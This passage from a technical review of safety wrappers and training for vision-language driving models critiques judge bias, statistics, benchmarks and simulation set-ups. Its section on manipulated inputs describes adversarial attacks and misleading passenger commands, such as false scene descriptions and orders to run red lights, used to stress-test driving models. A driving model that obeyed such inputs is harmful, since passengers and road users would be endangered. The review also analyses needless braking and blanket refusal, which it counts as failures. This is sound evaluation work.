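Without a wrapper, the DriveLM model's rate is 64.13% according to GPT-4o and 81.28% according to Qwen-3, so the two judges disagree on at least 17% of the answers and possibly as many as 55%. With GuardAD, their rates are only 3 points apart, but they may still be choosing different cases. GuardAD lowers the rate by 28.5 points according to GPT-4o and 48.5 according to Qwen-3.

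The judges also score the quality of answers on the accident clips, but they rank the two models differently. GPT-4o gave Dolphins 47.69 and DriveLM 42.42, while Qwen-3 gave Dolphins 10.05 and DriveLM 17.99. GPT-4o rated Dolphins' answers higher but also judged its accident rate to be much higher, so a quality score can't replace a safety measure.

GPT-4o both writes GuardAD's corrections and judges the answers, so it may score revised answers too leniently if they repeat its wording. Goel and colleagues found that language models give higher scores to models similar to themselves (see the section on second models). Suppose 60% of answers would lead to an accident, with or without the wrapper. If the judge normally detects 95% of these dangerous answers, but only 80% once they mention the hazard, the measured accident rate would fall from 57% to 48% while the true rate stayed at 60%.

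Using Qwen-3 as a judge provides a partial check, because it did not write the corrections in the main test. Its scores showed a larger benefit for DriveLM than GPT-4o's scores did, and somewhat smaller benefits for Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD. Both judges ranked GuardAD first and SafeAuto second for all three models. A bias toward GPT-4o's wording therefore can't explain the whole result, although both judges could be biased toward answers that sound cautious.

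A stronger check would have human reviewers grade 200 answers given with the wrapper and 200 given without it, not knowing which is which. If a judge agreed with the reviewers 90% of the time, the agreement rate for each group would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing the two rates matters most, because a judge that errs more often on one group biases the result.

#### Ten runs of the same thousand clips

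The standard deviations of the accident rates describe how much each rate varied when the researchers repeated the test ten times. They are at most 0.20 points, which makes the rates look very precise. Without a wrapper, the failure counts total 6,413, or 64.13% of 10,000 answers, which fits ten runs over the same 1,000 clips.

For the DriveLM model without a wrapper, the standard deviation is 0.13 points, or 1.3 clips. About seven clips with fifty-fifty outcomes would produce this much variation if the other 993 came out the same way in every run. Repeating the test therefore added almost no information about how the wrapper would perform in other accidents.

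That uncertainty depends on the number of different clips. For an accident rate p measured on n clips, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For GuardAD's rate of 35.61% over 1,000 clips, the standard error is 1.5 points, more than ten times the published standard deviation. The 95% interval for GuardAD's reduction on the DriveLM model runs from about 24 to 33 points. GuardAD's 10.87-point reduction on EM-VLM4AD is also clearly more than chance, but SafeAuto's 3.91-point reduction on that model might be due to chance, since the margin of error is 4.4 points. Comparing results clip by clip would narrow these intervals, because both versions of the model were tested on the same scenes.

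The calculation covers only accidents like those in the set. It leaves out the judges' errors, and it can't support conclusions about highways, because VRU-Accident has only six highway clips. Recorded scenes also don't respond to the car, and the calculation can't correct for that.

### Manipulated inputs and misleading instructions

Zhang, Yue and colleagues repeated the accident test with three kinds of deliberately manipulated input. These raised the DriveLM model's accident rate from 64% to 81–83% without a wrapper and from 36% to 51–53% with GuardAD. GuardAD still prevented many accidents, but it gave little protection against the manipulation itself, which raised the rate by 15 to 17 points with the wrapper and 17 to 19 points without it.

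The text gives GuardAD's average reduction under attack as 23.14 points, but the three reductions in the table average 30.85. Dividing their sum by four instead of three gives 23.14, so the figure in the text is probably an arithmetic error.

In the table, all 15 accident rates under attack, for the unprotected model and the four wrappers, exceed the corresponding normal rate by a whole number of percentage points. Differences between rates averaged over thousands of answers should include fractions of a point. The researchers may have measured each increase in a single run on 100 clips and added it to the normal rate, which would produce whole-number differences. Without an explanation for this pattern, the results support only a rough conclusion.

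A passenger can also mislead a driving model with ordinary sentences. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, test for this with SCD-Bench, a set of 5,043 questions about 824 road images. It has four parts:

- Unclear or contradictory commands, such as following "the bus" when there are two. The safe response is to ask which one.
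- Harmful commands. Some openly break the law, such as accelerating through a red light, while others are dangerous only in context, such as changing lanes and speeding up. The model should refuse.
- False descriptions of the scene, such as a police officer who isn't there. The model should disagree.
- Dilemmas after a failure such as lost brakes, with a choice between protecting the passengers, sacrificing them and minimising total harm. The score measures only how consistently a model chooses, so one that always protects its own passengers gets full marks.

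GPT-4o labels each response in the first three parts as safe, weakly safe or unsafe. It was also one of the models tested, and 83.2% of its responses were labeled safe. The best open model, InternVL2-8B, reached 53.5%, and four smaller or older models stayed below 6%. Because GPT-4o graded its own responses, its lead needs confirmation from another judge.

Two engineers checked GPT-4o's grades for one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and agreed with 99.74% of them. In three of the six groups of questions, GPT-4o had labelled at least 99% of the responses unsafe, so a program that always output "unsafe" would have agreed with GPT-4o almost as well as the engineers did. The 99.88% agreement in the groups with mixed labels is better evidence, but it doesn't cover harder cases. Another model, Phi-3.5-Vision, gave a "weakly safe" response to 73% of the contradictory commands, and a judge is more likely to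 err on vague responses like these.

SCD-Bench tests a model's knowledge of safe driving, not its ability to control a car. A model can refuse to run a red light and still plan a trajectory in which the car brakes too late. The benchmark also counts a request for clarification as safe, although the car keeps moving in the meantime. It is most useful for testing a wrapper that screens passengers' instructions before they reach the driving model.

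It also has no harmless instructions for comparison. A system that rejected every command and description, and asked for clarification each time, would score 100% on the first three parts but be useless for driving. Adding ordinary requests about the same images, such as "turn right at the next junction", would show how often a system refuses without good reason.

### Why routine questions don't measure needless braking

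For routine driving, Zhang, Yue and colleagues used the question set from *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023). Its nuScenes part has 4,871 frames with about 91 questions each, and another part comes from CARLA.

The questions for each frame follow the steps of a driving decision. The model identifies the important objects, predicts what they will do, and lists safe actions for the car. It then chooses a behaviour, which combines one of five speed classes with one of five steering classes, and finally gives waypoints. The questions form a graph, so a planning question about a nearby car can depend on an earlier answer about a pedestrian. The DriveLM model receives its earlier answers as context, so a mistake in one can affect later answers.

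Sima and colleagues score each kind of answer separately. They compare written answers with reference answers using a measure of text structure and a grade from GPT-3.5. For behaviour, they count how often the model chooses the right class. For waypoints, they measure the distance from the recorded path and the share of planned paths that lead to a collision.

The GuardAD study reports only grades from GPT-4o and Qwen-3 on this benchmark. GPT-4o's grades, on a scale up to 100, were:

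| Wrapper | DriveLM | Dolphins | EM-VLM4AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.39 | 44.95 | 66.40 |
| RoboFactory | 58.78 | 45.67 | 66.86 |
| Code-as-Monitor | 58.60 | 45.75 | 66.70 |
| SafeAuto | 60.08 | 47.67 | 67.87 |
| GuardAD | 61.36 | 48.95 | 68.42 |

GuardAD raises the average grade by 3.00 points when GPT-4o grades the answers and by 3.07 when Qwen-3 does. These gains are evidence that the wrapper doesn't damage ordinary answers overall, but they can't support Zhang, Yue and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards suit driving in general, beyond accident-prone scenes.

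An average over all questions hides rare mistakes. About a third of the questions in the nuScenes part concern planning. If the wrapper turned 5% of the planning answers into needless stops, and each of those answers dropped from 60 points to zero, the average grade would fall by only 1 point, which a gain elsewhere could easily offset. A car that made one decision a second with the same error rate would stop needlessly 180 times an hour.

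The choice of frames makes this worse. In the CARLA part, the researchers kept frames in which the simulated expert changed its decision, for instance from accelerating to braking. They also selected key frames in the nuScenes part. The material probably includes few long, uneventful stretches, where a needless stop is most obviously wrong.

The benchmark's behaviour labels would be a better measure than the grades, and using them would not require a language-model judge. Testers could take every frame in which the recorded car kept a normal speed and the driving model proposed the same, then count how often the wrapped model slowed or stopped.

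Even so, the set is too small to show that false alarms are rare. At the DriveLM model's pace of one answer every 1.36 s, 4,871 frames correspond to less than two hours of driving. If the wrapper raised no false alarms in that time, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.6 an hour.

### A test on uneventful driving

The tests do not measure the number of false alarms per hour and per kilometre on ordinary drives. Both rates are needed because the conversion between them depends on speed. One false alarm an hour is one every 10 km in slow traffic and one every 110 km on a motorway.

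The drives should be continuous recordings from the area where the car will operate, chosen without regard to what happens in them. They should include rain, darkness, queues and rows of parked cars, where the monitor is most likely to be wrong. For each drive, testers can:

1. Run the driving model and the wrapper together, and log every alarm and every change to an output.
2. Count consecutive alarms with the same cause as one event, so that a two-second alarm doesn't count 20 times.
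3. Have reviewers decide whether the driving model's own output would have been safe. The recording helps here. If the model proposed to keep going and the human driver did so without any trouble, an order to stop was probably needless.
4. Record what the wrapper did after each false alarm, since a repeated query usually does less harm than hard braking.

A builder needs 30 hours of driving without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per ten hours (see the earlier section on second models). Allowing for three false alarms raises this to about 78 hours, or some 3,100 km at an average of 40 km/h.

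*AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026) includes more than 600 dashcam clips of collisions, near-misses and drives without incident, so testers can compare how often a wrapper raises an alarm in each group. It can't replace long drives, because even 600 uneventful clips of 30 seconds each would add up to only five hours.

The wrapper should also be tested with the same settings on accident clips and uneventful drives. In the earlier cyclist example, a wrapper with an alarm threshold of 0.25 reacts to the first sighting, which would help on accident clips, while one with a threshold of 0.6 waits for the third and would raise fewer false alarms on quiet roads. If a report gave the accident rate for one threshold and the false-alarm rate for the other, the combined results would not describe the wrapper at either setting.

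## Testing in simulation and with human drivers

In a closed-loop test, if a wrapper brakes early for a pedestrian, the car is moving more slowly at the next decision, so gentle braking may then be enough. Mistakes also build up. If a wrapper stops the car behind a parked van and raises the same false alarm each time the car tries to pass, the car never finishes its route.

Good results on recordings often don't carry over to closed-loop tests. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) found that planners which did well in ordinary open-loop tests had critical flaws in closed-loop tests of dangerous situations. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that most entries in the nuPlan challenge, a competition based on real traffic data, scored well in open loop and significantly lower in closed loop.

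### Whether the simulator waits for the model

Delay can cause a collision in simulation only if the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h when a stationary car comes into view 25 m ahead, and braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 m. If the simulator freezes until the driving model answers "stop", the vehicle stops with 13 m to spare. If the simulator keeps running for the 1.36 s that DriveLM needs to give the same answer, the vehicle travels 19 m before braking and hits the car at about 35 km/h.

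CARLA can either wait for the driving software before each step (synchronous mode) or keep its clock running (asynchronous mode). CARLA benchmarks generally use synchronous mode, so they don't penalize slow models for their delay.

*Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark that GuardAD's designers later used. The paper doesn't specify which mode the benchmark runs in, but its routes come from an existing CARLA benchmark, so it probably also waits for the model's answer. The physical tests removed most of the effect of delay too. Small robot cars followed lanes on a test track, carrying out each command for 0.5 s before sending a new image. In the setup as described, a slow answer would make the trial longer without moving the car closer to an obstacle.

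### How the scores work

CARLA's main measures combine progress and safety:

- Route completion, R, is the share of the route that the car covers.
- The infraction penalty, P, starts at 1. Each collision, red-light violation or other infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1.
- The driving score is 100 × R × P, averaged over the routes.
- The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction.

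A wrapper can reduce infractions and still lower the driving score. Suppose a car without a wrapper covers 90% of a route and hits one vehicle, which carries a penalty factor of 0.6. Its driving score is 100 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 54. With the wrapper, the car hits nothing but gets stuck after 45% of the route, so its score is 45. The infraction penalty improves from 0.6 to 1, and the success rate is zero in both cases.

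On long routes, the same formula can give a higher score to a car that gets stuck than to one that finishes. If a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 5 km route, it scores 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8 for finishing. If a wrapper strands it after 2 km, it scores 100 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 14.4. The collision rate is the same in both cases, so testers should also report infractions per kilometre.

Bench2ADVLM also measures how the car drives. Efficiency is the car's relative speed, sampled after every 5% of the route, and comfort is the share of 20-frame stretches with smooth control. A skill score averages the results for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. A wrapper that makes the car crawl or brake sharply could lower efficiency or comfort without changing the success rate.

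### GuardAD on Bench2ADVLM

Bench2ADVLM lets a driving model that answers in words drive a simulated car. A second language model translates each answer into steering, throttle and brake commands, either by writing numbers or by choosing from a fixed list. The benchmark has 220 standard routes and 220 "threat scenarios" that software generates from the driving model's descriptions of the scene.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested GuardAD there with DriveLM as the driving model and LLaMA as the translator. The success rate rose from 8.46% to 12.32%, or from about 19 successful routes out of 220 to about 27. They report this increase of 3.86 percentage points as a gain of 45.60%, which is relative to the starting rate.

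About 193 routes still failed, which suggests the underlying model lacks much of the skill needed to drive them. A wrapper can block a dangerous "keep going", but that doesn't teach DriveLM to merge or steer around an obstacle. Zhang, Jin and colleagues got a similar gain without any safety check by letting DriveLM add a speed to its manoeuvre, which raised success on the standard routes from 9.09% to 12.52%. When the translator chose from the fixed list, using LLaVA instead of LLaMA cut DriveLM's success from 10.45% to 5.00%. How words are turned into controls therefore affects this result at least as much as GuardAD does.

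Other models drive far better than DriveLM, which scored about 39 on the standard routes with LLaMA as its translator. Hu and colleagues list a driving score of 85.94 for SimLingo on Bench2Drive, the source of those routes. Testing on a weak model also hides the harm from false alarms. If a wrapper causes a tenth of the routes that would otherwise succeed to fail, DriveLM loses about two routes, while a model that succeeds on 80% of the routes loses about 18.

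The 8.46% baseline is exactly the figure Zhang, Jin and colleagues published for DriveLM on the threat scenarios, with LLaMA choosing from the fixed list. GuardAD was probably tested on the same scenarios, and the baseline may have been taken from the earlier work instead of being run again. If so, small differences in the set-up could account for part of the gain.

Chance could also explain the gain. Treating the two results as separate samples of 220 routes gives a 95% interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 9.5. A route-by-route comparison could be more informative, but Zhang, Yue and colleagues give only the overall rates. If GuardAD fixed nine routes and spoiled none, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain, but fixing 20 and spoiling 11 would be weak evidence of a benefit.

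The paper illustrates the result with one route on which GuardAD prevented a wrong right turn and a collision. According to the main text, the car then drove straight on, but according to the caption, it stopped. A log of the commands would show which intervention avoided the collision.

### The comparison with a human driver

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also built a CARLA scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly runs into the car's lane. An experienced driver completed the scenario in a physical vehicle connected to the simulator. The researchers recorded what happened and gave the recordings to DriveLM, with and without GuardAD.

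| Condition | Collisions in 20 trials | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
| DriveLM | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |

The human had to notice the pedestrian, press the brake and wait for the car to slow down, whereas the models only had to produce a stop within the 2.5 s before the marked collision time. Nobody checked whether that stop would have prevented the collision.

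DriveLM's answer would often arrive too late for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, the car must start braking at 8 m/s² at least 0.87 s before it would reach the pedestrian. With GuardAD, DriveLM takes 1.77 s per answer on average, so its answer to an image from the start of the 2.5 s window arrives 0.73 s before contact. After an alarm, two full answers take about 2.72 s, which is longer than the window. The human's 35% and GuardAD's 40% therefore measure different things.

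In the recordings, the driver avoided 13 of the 20 collisions, so the collision time in those 13 trials can only be estimated. The driver may also have already been slowing down when the images were recorded, which could make the model's decision easier or harder than it would be at full speed.

The study also does not penalize needless stops, so a program that always answered "stop" would have a collision rate of zero. Adding trials in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement would reveal that such a program stops unnecessarily.

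Twenty trials are enough to show that the scenario was hard, since even the human's true collision rate is probably at least 18%, but too few to show that GuardAD helped. At best, GuardAD corrected five of DriveLM's failures and spoiled none of its successes. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, all five would go the same way in one study out of 16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

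If the true rates were 65% and 40%, a study with separate trials would need about 60 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the gap between the human and GuardAD to within 5 points would take roughly 720 trials per condition. One driver can't represent human drivers in general, even over many repetitions, and someone who has seen the pedestrian run out before will expect it. A better study would use many drivers, hide the dangerous moments among uneventful drives, and let the driving model control the simulated car in real time.

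### What each benchmark reveals about a wrapper

Bench2Drive has 220 safety-critical routes in CARLA (*SafeDrive*, 2026). *MomADv2* (2026) lists the same five abilities that make up Bench2ADVLM's skill score. Separate results for each ability can show whether a wrapper improves emergency braking but worsens merging or overtaking. However, many models have trained on the scenario types that CARLA benchmarks use, so a good result may partly reflect memorization.

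Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested seven driving models on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, averaging 219 m. Each pair consists of a standard scenario and a changed version with the same location and traffic but an unfamiliar element, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The change cut the models' success rate by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. A rule-based driver with access to the exact positions of all objects completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

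Some of the changed routes test whether a wrapper reacts when it should. In one group, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely all fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. A second vision-language model using the same camera might also miss the wall. A laser scanner can detect it, but one of the four models had laser data and still drove into the wall, so having the sensor isn't enough.

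Other routes test whether a wrapper intervenes unnecessarily when there are roadworks in the next lane, people standing on the pavement or a mailbox on the centre line. Most models kept high scores, but SimLingo slowed by about 10%, so testers should compare speeds as well as success rates. They should also inspect infractions. In Fail2Drive, stickers or snow on stop signs raised the share of scenarios in which SimLingo broke the stop rule from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, and a cautious wrapper could receive the same penalty.

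*AutoAgent0* reports that most of the Fail2Drive routes the car completed only with the wrapper had ended in collisions without it. On some other routes, the wrapper prevented a collision, but the car then stopped permanently because the wrapper found no acceptable way to continue. A success rate counts collisions and permanent stops alike as failures, so testers need to count them separately.

CARLA's artificial images may also put models trained on real images at a disadvantage. *HUGSIM* (2024) instead reconstructs real scenes in 3D, so the simulator can show what a camera would see when the car leaves its recorded path. According to *Latent-WAM++* (2026), HUGSIM's test set has 436 scenarios in four levels of difficulty, from easy (80 scenarios) to extreme (103). Some of the harder ones include aggressive vehicles.

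*MORE* (2026) gives HUGSIM's score at each moment as

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C) / 7,

where NC stands for no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for an adequate time to collision and C for comfort. HUGSIM averages these values and multiplies the result by route completion, so a car that never moves can't score well. Sharp braking can cost at most two-sevenths of the score at that moment. The official software treats 90% of the waypoints as a complete route, which means that a needless stop near the end may not reduce route completion at all.

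*Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a planner without cameras scored 32.2% on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, compared with 36.4% for a version with cameras. Because the score depends so little on seeing the road, it may barely rise when a wrapper detects more pedestrians. Testers should examine the collisions directly.

NavSafe-∞ also uses photorealistic scenes based on real drives. Its 280 scenarios cover 28 categories of safety-relevant events, so it is suitable for finding the types of accident that a wrapper misses. But each category has only ten scenarios on average, so one changed outcome moves a category's success rate by about 10 points. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that only some of its scenarios need an immediate reaction.

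*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested a method for choosing among a model's candidate trajectories. On NavSafe-∞ scenarios, the method raised the success rate of a version of ReCogDrive, one of the models that barely reacted to inserted pedestrians, from 29.40% to 31.07%. When the method was tested on Alpamayo 1.5 in another simulator, the average score rose but collisions became slightly more common. A wrapper can also raise the average score while collisions increase, and a single overall score would hide the increase.

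| Benchmark | Most useful for checking | What its results may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Which driving abilities the wrapper helps or harms | Failures with unfamiliar objects |
| Fail2Drive | Missed hazards and reactions to harmless objects | Errors on real camera images |
| HUGSIM | Behaviour with realistic images and aggressive traffic | Whether the car saw the hazard |
| NavSafe-∞ | Which types of dangerous event remain | Small changes within a category |

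### A test protocol

A builder should start with a driving model that already completes most of the routes, then freeze the wrapper's settings before the final test. Fail2Drive bans training on its new scenarios and objects, and the wrapper's detector should not be trained on them either.

1. Run every route with and without the wrapper, starting from the same traffic and random seed. Include uneventful routes. Record collisions, other infractions, blocked routes, speed and distance for each run.
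2. Log every alarm and every change to an output, as on the uneventful recorded drives. A simulator also allows a check that is impossible on the road: testers can restart just before an alarm and let the driving model continue without the intervention. If it gets through safely in repeated runs, the alarm was probably false.
3. Switch off one component at a time, such as the monitor's memory of earlier frames, the second query or the steering limit. Li and colleagues' result, in which constant limits did the work attributed to the wrapper, shows why this matters. Add a version that simply drives more slowly, with the same average speed as the wrapped car. If it prevents as many collisions, the monitor contributes little.
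4. Inject the delay. Hold the previous command until the new answer would have arrived on the car's own computer. At CARLA's usual 20 steps a second, DriveLM's 1.36 s becomes 27 steps, and two answers take about 54. Test the slowest responses as well as the average.
5. Calculate intervals over routes, not individual runs. Average the repeated runs of each route first, then find the difference d between the wrapped and unwrapped results.

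The 95% interval for the wrapper's average effect is approximately

mean(d) ± 1.96 s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of d across the routes and n is the number of routes. With 220 routes and a standard deviation of 0.35 in the success results, the margin is 4.6 percentage points.

Testing the model with and without the wrapper on the same routes greatly reduces the number of routes needed. Suppose the wrapper prevents failures on 10% of routes but causes new ones on 5%, raising the success rate from 60% to 65%. Testers would need about 470 routes for an 80% chance of detecting this gain. If they used different routes for the two versions, they would need nearly 1,500 for each.

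Showing that collisions are rare takes many runs, even if none occur. If the true collision rate per run is p, the chance of no collision in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A test with no collision in 300 independent runs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. If one collision occurs, testers need about 475 runs to support the same claim.

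Running each of Fail2Drive's 100 changed routes three times doesn't provide 300 independent runs, because the same hazards recur. Even 300 different routes of that length would cover only 66 km. A 1% collision rate would mean one collision every 22 km, although every route would contain a deliberately difficult situation.

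## Choosing between a wrapper, further training and both

If tests show that a driving model is unsafe, a builder can put a wrapper around it, train it further, or do both. A wrapper is easier to inspect and update, and it works without access to the weights. Training can improve the model's first answer without adding delay. Doing both reduces accidents further only if each prevents some accidents that the other would not.

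### The case for a wrapper

A wrapper continues to enforce a safety requirement when the driving model changes. Training does not guarantee this, as Theodoridis and colleagues found when they compared three successive versions of ReCogDrive. ReCogDrive's developers first fine-tuned a vision-language model on driving scenes, then trained the system to imitate recorded drivers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own plans.

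The table gives each version's overall NAVSIM score for routine driving. The other columns show how much the share of safe plans rose, in percentage points, when an object in the path was visible to the model. These figures are for cars below 20 km/h that would reach the object in 2 s.

| Version | Routine score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on driving scenes | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
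| After imitation | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |

Each training stage improved routine driving but weakened the reaction to hazards. The first two versions produce trajectories in different ways, which may explain part of the largest drop. But SimWAM's reactions also weakened after reinforcement learning. Emergencies are rare in the training data, so a model's routine score can rise while its handling of emergencies gets worse.

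A team that watched only the routine score would have seen both updates as improvements. A distance check outside the model would have applied the same limit to all three versions.

A wrapper is also easier to change. If a city introduces a new sign, an engineer can add a predicate and a rule, then test what they detect and how often they raise false alarms. Retraining changes weights the model uses in many situations, so testers have to repeat the whole test programme. If a supplier offers the driving model only as a service, the builder may be unable to train it.

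### The case for training

Retraining a network without changing its size doesn't slow its answers. With GuardAD, DriveLM has to answer twice when the monitor raises an alarm, which takes about 2.7 s in total. If training makes the first answer safe, the car doesn't have to wait for a second one.

Training can also use information the rules leave out. A camera image may show a pedestrian looking at a phone or a ball rolling out between parked cars, but a rule-based monitor can use only the predicates someone wrote for it.

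A missing skill, such as merging, also calls for training. GuardAD couldn't supply one, and DriveLM still failed most of its simulated routes.

After further training, nobody can read the new behaviour from the weights, so testers have to infer it from examples. The next round of training may also remove it.

### Teaching ReCogDrive to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues tested how easily a model that barely reacts to an object in its path can learn to brake for it. Their first idea was to add scenes with inserted objects to ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning, which generates a group of plans for each scene, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. If every plan gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that scene.

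In a check of 300 hazardous scenes, with 32 plans for each (four times the usual number), the plans' scores differed within only 26.3% of the scenes. Training would have reinforced a safe plan in only four scenes (1.3%). For stationary cars, the scores never differed. The model almost never braked hard enough by chance, so there was nothing to reward.

#### The training material

The researchers therefore calculated what the car should have done. They kept the path of the recorded car, marked a stopping point 1 m before the object, and chose a constant deceleration

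a = min( v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s² ),

where v₀ is the starting speed and Δs the distance to the stopping point. After t seconds, the target plan has covered v₀t − ½at², until the car stops.

At 30 km/h, with an object 12.5 m ahead, Δs is 11.5 m and the target deceleration is 3.0 m/s². This assumes the car starts braking at once. If the brakes take effect half a second later, the car needs 4.7 m/s² to stop at the same point. A builder who copies the recipe should include that delay in the targets.

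The training scenes came from 1,957 moments in NAVSIM's training recordings, separate from the test drives. The researchers made 11,742 hazardous scenes with pedestrians and cars in the path, and as many harmless ones with the same objects beside the path. Each of the three training passes also used 11,742 unedited scenes. For harmless and unedited scenes, the target was what the recorded driver did. Without the harmless scenes, the model could have learned to brake for any object that looked drawn in.

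Training changed only the action head, the part of ReCogDrive that produces the trajectory, and left the vision-language model as it was. It took 276 updates, and the researchers did not tune the training settings.

#### The results

The fine-tuning started from the imitation version of ReCogDrive. The table shows the model's results before and after fine-tuning, averaged over all four look-ahead times for tests that used them.

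| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars: gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Inserted animals: gain in safe plans from seeing the animal | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles: share of safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Real stationary vehicles: speed at contact | 21.4 km/h | 14.3 km/h |
| Routine driving: overall score | 86.2 | 86.0 |
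| Routine driving: progress score | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Routine driving: no-collision score | 98.1 | 98.7 |

The animals, among them a cow and a camel, were absent from the training scenes. The model's smaller but substantial gain on them suggests that it learned something more general than braking for pedestrians and cars. However, the same software drew the animals, so signs of editing could have helped the model.

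The earlier test with real stationary vehicles rules this out, because it left the camera images unedited. The 54.2% result is better than it sounds, because braking could have made at most about 75% of the plans safe. In the quarter of these tests with 0.5 s to contact, the reported speed was at least 36 km/h, and braking at 8 m/s² can stop a car before contact only from below 29 km/h.

Training only the action head was enough to produce braking, so the frozen vision-language model must already have contained enough information to tell that the path was blocked. This agrees with the finding that Alpamayo models often recognise a pedestrian but fail to slow enough. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that a builder can train emergency behaviours directly, because the endless variety of rare scenes requires only a few of them.

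In 0.9% of the original, hazard-free scenes, the fine-tuned model planned at least 20% less distance than before, though it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s² there. If ordinary driving produced the same rate and the car planned once a second, this would happen about 32 times an hour. Some of the slowdowns may be sensible, but training, like a wrapper, can cause needless braking. This braking is harder to notice than a wrapper's false alarms because no monitor logs it.

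The test was open-loop and covered one kind of hazard, an object close ahead. More than half of the plans for inserted pedestrians and cars were probably still unsafe. The researchers also did not test whether the braking survives later reinforcement learning, which had previously weakened ReCogDrive's reactions. A builder who wants the higher score on routine driving that reinforcement learning brings should teach braking after it, or repeat the hazard test when training ends.

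### Preference training on LMDrive

Li and colleagues tried to make LMDrive safer with far broader training and found no overall benefit. They collected 51,124 rankings in Town01, one of CARLA's simulated towns. Each ranking lists an expert's action first, followed by two or three rejected actions in order of increasing risk.

Training raises the probability of the correct ranking. For M actions, that probability is

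P(ranking) = Π exp(βrᵢ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(βrⱼ),

where the product runs over the positions i. The term rᵢ is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to choose action i, and β controls how sharply the training separates the actions. Li and colleagues set β to 0.35 for turns, pedestrians and red lights, and to 0.12 for normal driving.

A known flaw of ranking alone is that the ranking can improve even as the expert's action becomes less likely. For example, the probability of the expert's action might fall from 0.40 to 0.20 while that of a rejected action falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The model is then half as likely to choose the expert's action. Li and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards a high probability for the expert's action.

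On the study's 16 routes in eight towns, the driving score was 32.54 before training and 32.49 after it. Route completion fell from 48.3% to 44.9%, and the infraction score rose from 0.729 to 0.754. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance. The intervals are wide enough to include a true gain or loss of about 4 points in the driving score, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of training.

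Li and colleagues suggest that the model adapted too closely to Town01, so gains there were cancelled by losses elsewhere. This is plausible, but the overall score can't confirm it.

Rewriting the input text did help the retrained model, raising its driving score by 8.0 points, though with the simulator's exact positions.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since LMDrive's training set was larger. The experiments differ in almost everything else.

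| | ReCogDrive | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to learn | To brake for an object in its path | To prefer safer actions in seven kinds of situation |
| Training material | 35,226 scenes per pass, one-third with a hazard in the path | 51,124 rankings, 3.1% of them with pedestrians |
| Part that changed | The action head | Small added layers throughout the language model |
| Test scenes | New drives from the same dataset | Whole routes, mostly in towns absent from training |
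| Main measure | Safe plans for one hazard | Driving score for the whole route |

Turns and normal driving make up 68% of the LMDrive rankings, while only about 1,600 rankings involve pedestrians and 1,400 involve red lights. But ReCogDrive got thousands of examples of the behaviour it lacked, each with a full trajectory to copy.

The choice of measure matters just as much. ReCogDrive's overall score on routine driving also failed to improve, falling by 0.2 points. Its large gain appears only in tests with an object in the path. Even if Li and colleagues' training had improved LMDrive's reaction to pedestrians, a driving score dominated by other failures might not have changed much. Theodoridis and colleagues might have found a smaller gain if they had tested on whole routes in unfamiliar towns.

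The comparison therefore can't show that imitating calculated trajectories is better than preference training. It does support a modest recommendation that builders choose a specific missing behaviour, include similar scenes where that behaviour would be wrong, and test both the behaviour and complete drives. The drives should include places absent from the training data.

### SafeAuto: training and checking with the same predicates

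SafeAuto uses the rule verifier described earlier and also changes the driving model in two ways. One change makes the model better at writing numbers, and the other shows it similar past scenes.

#### A loss for numbers

Many driving models write a speed such as 12.46 m/s one digit at a time. The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct digit. If the correct second digit is 2, a model that puts its remaining probability on 3 gets the same loss as one that puts it on 9, although 9 is seven times as far from 2.

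Zhang and colleagues replace the single correct digit with a bell-shaped target around it. For each number, their loss is

L = Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Dᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the model's distribution over the ten possible digits at position i, Dᵢ is the target distribution, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The weight wᵢ falls from left to right, so the leading digits count most.

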